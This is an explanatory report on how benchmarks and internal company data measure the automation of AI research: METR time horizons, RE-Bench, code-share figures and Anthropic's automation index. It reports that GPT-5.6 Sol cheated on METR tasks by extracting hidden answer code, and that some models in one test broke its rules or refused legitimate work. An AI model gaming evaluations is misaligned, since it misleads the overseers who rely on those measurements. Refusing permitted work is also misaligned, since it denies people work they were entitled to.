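# Leading and trailing indicators of AI research automation: benchmark results and internal company data

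## What is being measured, and what makes an indicator leading or trailing

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems, including ideas, code, experiments and training runs. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models for part of this work. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so estimates of how much AI R&D has been automated rely on two kinds of evidence. Benchmarks are fixed, scored sets of tasks that evaluators run in the same way on different models. Company usage data are internal records of how a company's staff and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) do research. These records include logs, the share of code that models wrote, and the division of computing power among projects.

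In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the findings of a workshop that compared benchmarks with internal company data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes benchmarks as possible leading indicators, which change before the thing one wants to know about, and company data as a trailing indicator, which changes only afterwards. Whether this is right depends on which of three easily confused things one wants to know: what the models can do, how much of the AI research they do, or how fast they are improving.

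### What the work consists of

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their daily work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Coding and debugging, which often take a lot of time, fall under experiment design. Choosing a research direction takes relatively little time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. If they were right, the share of working hours that AI takes over could be a poor measure of how much it contributes to the research.

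Toner and colleagues map Owen's areas onto the two main technical jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, monitor experiments and build datasets.

The research institute Epoch AI published a much finer breakdown in June 2026. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after a database of about 1,000 American occupations, splits AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. The list still helps in interpreting benchmarks because it shows which parts of the job a rising score covers and which it leaves out, such as coordinating five projects at once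 with no clear criterion of success.

### Automation and acceleration

Automation of AI research is the use of AI to carry out parts of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with a stated earlier period. Toner and colleagues define automation more loosely, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Their definition makes it hard to test whether automation causes acceleration, because a use of AI counts as automation only if it accelerates progress.

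Suppose a team's projects last ten weeks, four of them spent coding. A model takes over the coding and finishes it in an afternoon. If nothing else changes, projects now last about six weeks. But if the team then needs four weeks to check code that none of its members wrote, projects still last ten weeks even though AI does all the coding. A milder version of this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the code, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Acceleration can also happen without automation. For example, a company that buys more chips may improve its models faster with no change in who does the research.

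Some of the most quoted figures measure neither. Uplift is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to derive uplift from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of the job, this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa assumed that each line matched older code in quality and verbosity, applied standard economic models, and estimated an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

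Even a correct figure for uplift would not show how much AI research has accelerated, because research needs computing power as well as people. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as one that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, which need not make AI research as a whole five times faster.

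AI development can also accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and objected that the company's argument missed this possibility. By November, METR thought it had found such acceleration. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Human researchers still controlled the process and used the models largely as assistants.

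### From capability to faster progress

Benchmarks and company data measure different steps of the same process. A model first gains a capability, such as diagnosing why a training run crashed. Staff then start using it for that task, so engineers spend fewer hours on crashes and more experiments finish each month. This speeds up research, which leads to better models, and the process repeats. In October 2024, the policy research organisation RAND described this loop as a possible compounding effect, in which each generation of AI helps companies reach the next one faster, though it judged the effects at the time to be minor.

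Any of the steps can fail. Staff may not trust the model with the task, or checking its output may take up the time it saves. Owen thought it unclear how automating single tasks would translate into faster projects, given limits on computing power and possibly diminishing returns. The later steps are also hard to observe, even for people with full access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

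An indicator leads or trails only in relation to a target somewhere on this chain. It leads if it tends to move some months before the target, and trails if it tends to move some months after. For example, METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI tools had raised their speed, and the value of what they produced, around March 2026. Their answers trail adoption, since people can only report on tools they already use. But training a new model takes time, so the same answers could lead a measured speed-up in model progress, if they are accurate. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and worries most that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

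Benchmark scores can also be leading or trailing indicators, depending on what they are compared with. A score on a coding test may lead engineers' adoption of a model, but it trails the research that produced the model. METR used benchmark scores as a trailing indicator for its figure of 1.9, treating them as a record of research that had already happened.

Chan and colleagues note that benchmark scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Benchmarks leave out ambiguous objectives, coordination across projects and much else that researchers deal with, so a model could do very well on them weeks or years before it could do the job.

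### The CSET workshop and its indicators

CSET held its closed-door workshop over a day and a half in July 2025, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Those named by Toner and colleagues include Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at the American defence research agency DARPA, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They also include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, which forecasts very rapid progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which forecasts slower progress. The group generated and ranked a long list of indicators, and the published selection falls into three categories.

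| Category | Examples | Stated advantages | Stated drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metrics for broad AI capabilities | Completing long tasks; handling "messy" tasks with imprecise specifications; learning new facts and skills on the fly | May lead; useful for other purposes too | Hard to turn into a working measure; do not measure automation directly |
| Benchmarks specific to AI R&D | Tests of engineering, experiments, ideation and strategy | May lead; quantitative and repeatable, so easier to compare | Unlikely to reflect real use fully; hard to design for higher-level work |
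| Signs from inside AI companies | R&D spending; hiring; size of delegated tasks; new kinds of task; gap between internal and public models; measured R&D progress; researchers' impressions | Reflect real use; measure the questions of interest directly | May trail; hard to collect consistently and in enough detail; may reveal proprietary information |

Toner and colleagues also marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable. They marked all three broad metrics, none of the benchmarks specific to AI R&D, and three of the seven company signs: the size and sophistication of delegated tasks, measurements of R&D progress, and researchers' impressions.

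Among the broad metrics, they singled out METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability. It had been rising on a fairly uniform trend, which made it unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. That advantage may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported from METR's own evaluations that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

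For the benchmarks the workshop produced a ladder of research tasks, in roughly increasing order of sophistication and apparent difficulty of automation:

1. Software and hardware engineering, which includes coding, debugging, managing computer clusters and chip design.
2. Conducting experiments: implementing them, gathering data and analysing it.
3. Ideation, meaning the proposal of experiments and the drawing of lessons from them.
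4. Strategy and leadership, or setting a direction, choosing priorities and orchestrating whole research campaigns.

The lower two rungs roughly match the research engineer's job, and the upper two match the scientist's. Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks only for the lower two. A realistic test of the upper rungs would need a company's codebases, datasets and records of past experiments, which are either proprietary or so public that models may have trained on them.

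This weakens the case for benchmarks as leading indicators where it matters most, in predicting full automation. Full automation requires models to reach the top rung, and according to the workshop, there may be little data on upper-rung tasks until shortly before that happens. A partial workaround is to measure how long models take to get from the first rung to the second and from the second to the third, which may help predict when they will reach the fourth.

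### The claim about company data

Compared with benchmark results, Toner and colleagues write, information about AI use inside companies may be harder to collect consistently, may give a less detailed picture, and "would serve as a trailing (rather than leading) indicator". Unlike benchmarks, it would reflect real use. Their summary table is more cautious about timing and says only that such signs "may be trailing indicators". The claim breaks into four parts, and some could hold while others fail:

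- Consistency. Do two companies, or one company in two different quarters, count the same thing in the same way?
- Detail. Do the figures separate coding from the design of experiments and from the choice of what to study?
- Timing. Does recorded use move after benchmark scores, and by how much?
- Realism. Do the records capture research as people actually do it, better than test tasks can?

Realism is the least disputed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. But Anthropic controls much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

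The lack of detail in company data seems to reflect what companies release more than what they could record. Epoch AI suggests sorting internal usage logs by task, such as "deciding what experiment to run next", which would give more detail than any benchmark score.

Company data should trail benchmark results because capabilities precede adoption, but the company signs on the CSET list come at different stages of that process. Toner and colleagues read a shift in spending towards AI agents as a sign of the value that a company *expects* from them, which would make it a leading indicator of automation. They think hiring patterns could be very slow to change, because AI might sideline human researchers before anyone changes the hiring plan. They also report that staff often use new models before the public release, so outsiders may see a benchmark score only after adoption has begun.

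### What new data may fail to settle

Better indicators might not settle the argument that prompted the workshop. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress with an early plateau. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to four pictures of how automation proceeds. In the first, AI does more and more of the work and the gains compound, so the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the second, automation spreads just as widely, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back all the rest. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so progress may be very rapid while people remain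 central to it.

A rising share of automated work is consistent with the early part of all four, and a measured acceleration of the size METR reported probably is too.

People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can each explain away apparent evidence against their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame the software tools, which would soon improve. When the share of automatable tasks grows, those expecting fast progress see momentum, while those expecting slow progress reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that progress will stall next. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an "intelligence explosion" in advance, though they want companies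 and governments to collect the data more systematically.

Some indicators distinguish between the pictures better than others. If human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of hard-to-automate work, that favours the expanding-pie picture. Only records from inside the companies could show this, since a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks cannot include work that did not exist when it was written.

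## Benchmark tests of AI research tasks

In a research benchmark, an AI agent gets a problem, a computer and a limit on time or computing power, and a program scores its submission. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is the standard early example, with seven environments that each pose a machine-learning engineering problem. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words) and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, the agent runs experiments on small models to predict the best settings for a larger one.

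To provide a comparison for raw scores such as running times and error rates, METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the same environments. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found some improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

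That was in 2024. METR later counted an RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) published success rates for two Claude models, released about two and a half months apart, on the four public RE-Bench tasks that the older one did not always pass:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
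| Train a small language model to chat, by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get a model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict good settings from small-scale experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. The tasks became saturated less than two years after METR released them, meaning that models passed nearly every time and the pass mark could no longer be used to tell which of two good models was better.

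Other early benchmarks tested different parts of AI research. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, so it came with human leaderboards. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) groups it with other fixed-task engineering tests. PaperBench required agents to replicate whole AI research papers from scratch, according to a survey of such tests in *SEAR* (2026), a robotics paper. The survey also describes PostTrainBench (2026), which tests whether agents can automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one.

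AIRS-Bench, also from 2026, compares AI agents' results with published research on 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, in fields from language modelling to bioinformatics. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, but no code to start from. The agent's score depends on how far it gets from the worst agent's result towards the best published one, measured on a logarithmic scale of distance from a perfect result.

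Suppose the worst agent reaches 50% accuracy, the best published method reaches 95%, and a new agent reaches 90%. On an ordinary scale, the new agent gains 40 of the 45 possible points and scores about 0.89. On the logarithmic scale, it scores log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70, because it cuts the error fivefold, from 50% to 10%, while the published method cuts it tenfold, to 5%. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to the last few points, which is reasonable because they are usually the hardest to gain.

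*1GC-7RC* (2026) gave agents seven tasks and a single graphics card, and found that proprietary frontier models beat open-source ones. Some models also broke the rules of the test or refused legitimate work. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks and found that a more complex search strategy did not always produce better results. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), a review of this literature, concluded that agents can match or beat human experts on short, well-defined tasks but still fall behind on long ones. METR found roughly the same pattern with RE-Bench in 2024, although the tasks now considered short involve much more work.

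Nearly all of this work is engineering and experiments on the CSET workshop's ladder of research tasks. AIRS-Bench requires agents to come up with ideas, but it scores only the resulting accuracy, so an agent gets no credit for an interesting idea that fails.

### How the time horizon works

A score of 0.70 on AIRS-Bench and a place on a Kaggle leaderboard have no common unit. METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a common unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 others that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 very short ones. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

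Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times or, where METR had none, a researcher's estimate. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The parameters h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

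The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example. On METR's old suite its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The ratio of the two is 10.7, so β must be ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Putting that back into the first formula gives the model's predicted success on tasks of any length:

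| Task length for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This curve is very flat. It is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the two published numbers imply a 20% horizon of 10.7 times 289 minutes, or almost 52 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite.

The Decoder interpreted the gap between the two horizons as a sign that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. Some of the gap may instead come from how the curve is fitted. The curve's shape implies that a model almost never fails very short tasks, but models occasionally do, which flattens the fitted curve. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80%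 horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. METR also found in March 2026 that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too flat, and the Opus 4.5 figures date from before the correction.

The 27-minute figure is therefore not an independent measurement of reliability. The 289-minute figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's developers wrote for METR (2026) that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

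A five-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people five hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

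The people whose times set METR's scale were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' performance fitted the contractors' times. Researchers at an AI company mostly work on code they know, so a task rated at five hours on METR's scale could take them less than an hour.

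### The measurement ceiling

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has been running out of them. The version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR calculates that about a fifth of its estimates are wrong by a factor of more than four. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are.

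Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimated horizon a lot. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones, and almost all of the difference came from its high scores on RE-Bench. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

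Cheating makes this worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

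| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI R&D. Because the time-horizon test had produced no usable result, METR based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

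METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, was partly a response to this problem. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

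Anthropic has also stated that its own research evaluations are saturating. One of its tests measures how much a model can speed up code for training an AI model, and has no pass mark. Anthropic reported speed-ups of about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026.

A score like this can keep rising after a pass/fail test has saturated, but 52x is hard to interpret because it depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains a company's main models, so a 52-fold improvement there is unlikely. These models also seem to be best at optimisation. METR noted that Opus 4.6 did particularly well on such tasks, both in RE-Bench and in Anthropic's own evaluations.

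### Passing a test and doing the job

Most of these benchmarks rely on automatic scoring, which limits the tasks they can include. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so any task suitable for a benchmark is also suitable for training. METR's January post on the limits of time horizons makes this point and concludes that it is hard to write gradable tasks without overestimating real-world performance at least slightly.

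METR (2026) measured one part of the gap with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution passes if it satisfies the project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to merge them (accept them into the project). The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

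The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

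METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Still, the study shows that for those models a score of 60% did not mean 60% of the solutions were ready to use.

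*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to running a whole research project than fixing a bug is. It took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

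The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed graphics processor crashes and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault that needed a human was a bug in the agent software. This surprised the co-authors. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

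AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, but cannot be sure, because a tool that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

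Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that others can check them. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

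How much this matters for automation depends on how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended research of this kind, a question Kirgis and colleagues don't answer. Much of that work may consist of improving a known metric, such as the cost of a training run. RE-Bench and Anthropic's speed-up test may be better guides to that part of the work than a conference paper.

### Why benchmarks remain useful

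Benchmarks are still needed because the more realistic tests are slow and small. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on each question and were willing to spend days grading the answer. They describe automatically scored tests as objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, and present their own method as a complement to them.

When a new model comes out, METR can test it with about 1,000 attempts at the same tasks used for earlier models. This could in principle take a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The results can still serve as a leading indicator because they arrive while staff are only starting to use the model.

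Benchmarks also record every attempt at every task, so other people can analyze a result in more detail than a single headline figure allows. METR used these records to trace the jump in Opus 4.6's horizon to a few RE-Bench tasks, recalculate old scores after finding its fitting mistake, and show how GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon changed under three different rules.

Comparisons between models are also more reliable than any one model's score. If the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too high, but much of this error cancels when METR calculates how fast horizons are growing. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time had a margin of error of about 19%, compared with a factor of two or more for individual models' horizons. The choice of tasks still affects the trend somewhat. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on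 the new one.

A benchmark that overstates real ability by a constant amount could still help predict automation, because forecasters could correct for the error. If the gap widened over time, rising scores would reflect less and less real improvement. There is little evidence on whether such gaps widen. In the merge study, the maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automated ones, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on tidy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

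## Records of how AI companies use their own models

Company records avoid the main problem with benchmarks because they cover the research itself, not tasks written for a test. But each company decides what to count, and their choices differ. Google and Anthropic have published the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic has also rated how much of its research AI leads, and OpenAI has measured how long its agents run, what they work on and how often they succeed.

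### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

Anthropic has reported a more recent and much higher figure. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have also publicly estimated the share at over 90%, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Press reports have used both numbers. The Next Web gave 80%, while a headline in The Decoder gave over 90%.

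The 80% figure is the better one because it comes from a count of merged lines. It probably understates Claude's share, since the software that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote either.

Before Anthropic published this count, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone runs once. The choice of definition could therefore change the figure by as much as 40 percentage points. By May 2026 Anthropic's two figures were much closer together, partly because no share can exceed 100%. Code shares are starting to saturate, as benchmarks do. An increase from 80% to 90% halves the share of code that AI does not write, and an increase from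 90% to 95% halves it again, but both increases look small on a chart.

### Lines of code per engineer

The amount of code has no such upper limit. The number of lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, as models worked on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, which is the rise that Kwa analysed.

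Anthropic calls the increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. Its staff's own estimates of how much more they produced were about half as high. The company says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code, but models may still write longer code than people would.

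Together, the 80% share and the eightfold rise seem to imply that engineers write more code by hand than in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If engineers now merge eight times as much code and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before, and one employee quoted by the company had not written any for about five months. Much of the remainder is more likely to be generated code, or Claude's code that the attribution software missed. If Claude's true share were 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the 2024 total, so a difference of ten percentage points turns an apparent rise in handwritten code into an apparent fall.

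In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its internal research as a whole significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code.

By Amdahl's law, these figures are compatible even if one takes the eightfold rise at face value. Suppose coding used to take up a fraction f of the time that a project needs, coding is now eight times as fast, and nothing else has changed. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

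1 / (1 − f + f/8)

The overall speedup stays below two if f is less than 4/7, or about 57%. A team that used to spend 40% of its time on coding would finish its projects only about 1.5 times as fast.

### One month of code, three shares

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on the unit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in a month. An AI agent wrote 20 of them, each 700 lines long. People wrote the other 80, each 75 lines long, but in 40 of these, ten of the lines came from an AI autocomplete tool. AI wrote 14,400 of the 20,000 lines, or 72%, but it wrote only 20% of the changes by itself and contributed to 60% of them.

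| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 14,400 of 20,000 | 72% |
| Merged changes that an agent wrote | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Merged changes with any AI code that an engineer accepted | 60 of 100 | 60% |

All three shares are correct, but they can change independently. If the agent makes the same 20 changes the next month in half as many lines, its share of lines falls by 15 points to 57% and the other two shares stay the same, even though the agent has done the same work, arguably better.

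Readers cannot calculate the 20% or the 60% from the 72% share alone. They would need a list of the changes, with the author and length of each. Benchmark results usually come with such a list. Companies' version-control systems record every change, but the companies publish only the total.

Even with the full list, a rising share could mean either that the models have improved or that the team had more routine work to do, because the work changes from month to month. A benchmark avoids this ambiguity because every model gets the same tasks.

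### Success in real sessions

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude succeeds at the tasks its staff give it. It sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

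One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

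It is hard to tell how much of the 50-point rise comes from better models. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and as they learn which requests work, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. But they may also give harder problems to a model they trust more, which would lower the rate.

Another Anthropic study avoids this difficulty by turning old sessions into a test. The company took 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had spent time on an unproductive direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

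Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Comparing the models with each other is more useful, because they were all tested on the same moments. This comparison also covers part of ideation, for which CSET workshop participants knew of no benchmark.

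### The Anthropic R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. The index uses the scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June for its list of research tasks. Anthropic calls the steps automation levels, or ALs:

| Level | Label | What AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
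| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing, without changing how people work |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
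| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic built the index in three steps:

1. It gathered internal work records. These include messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and other documentation, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.
2. Its own models rated the R&D tasks in these records from AL0 to AL5.
3. It calculated the share of the work at each level and charted the results from August 2025 onwards, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes.

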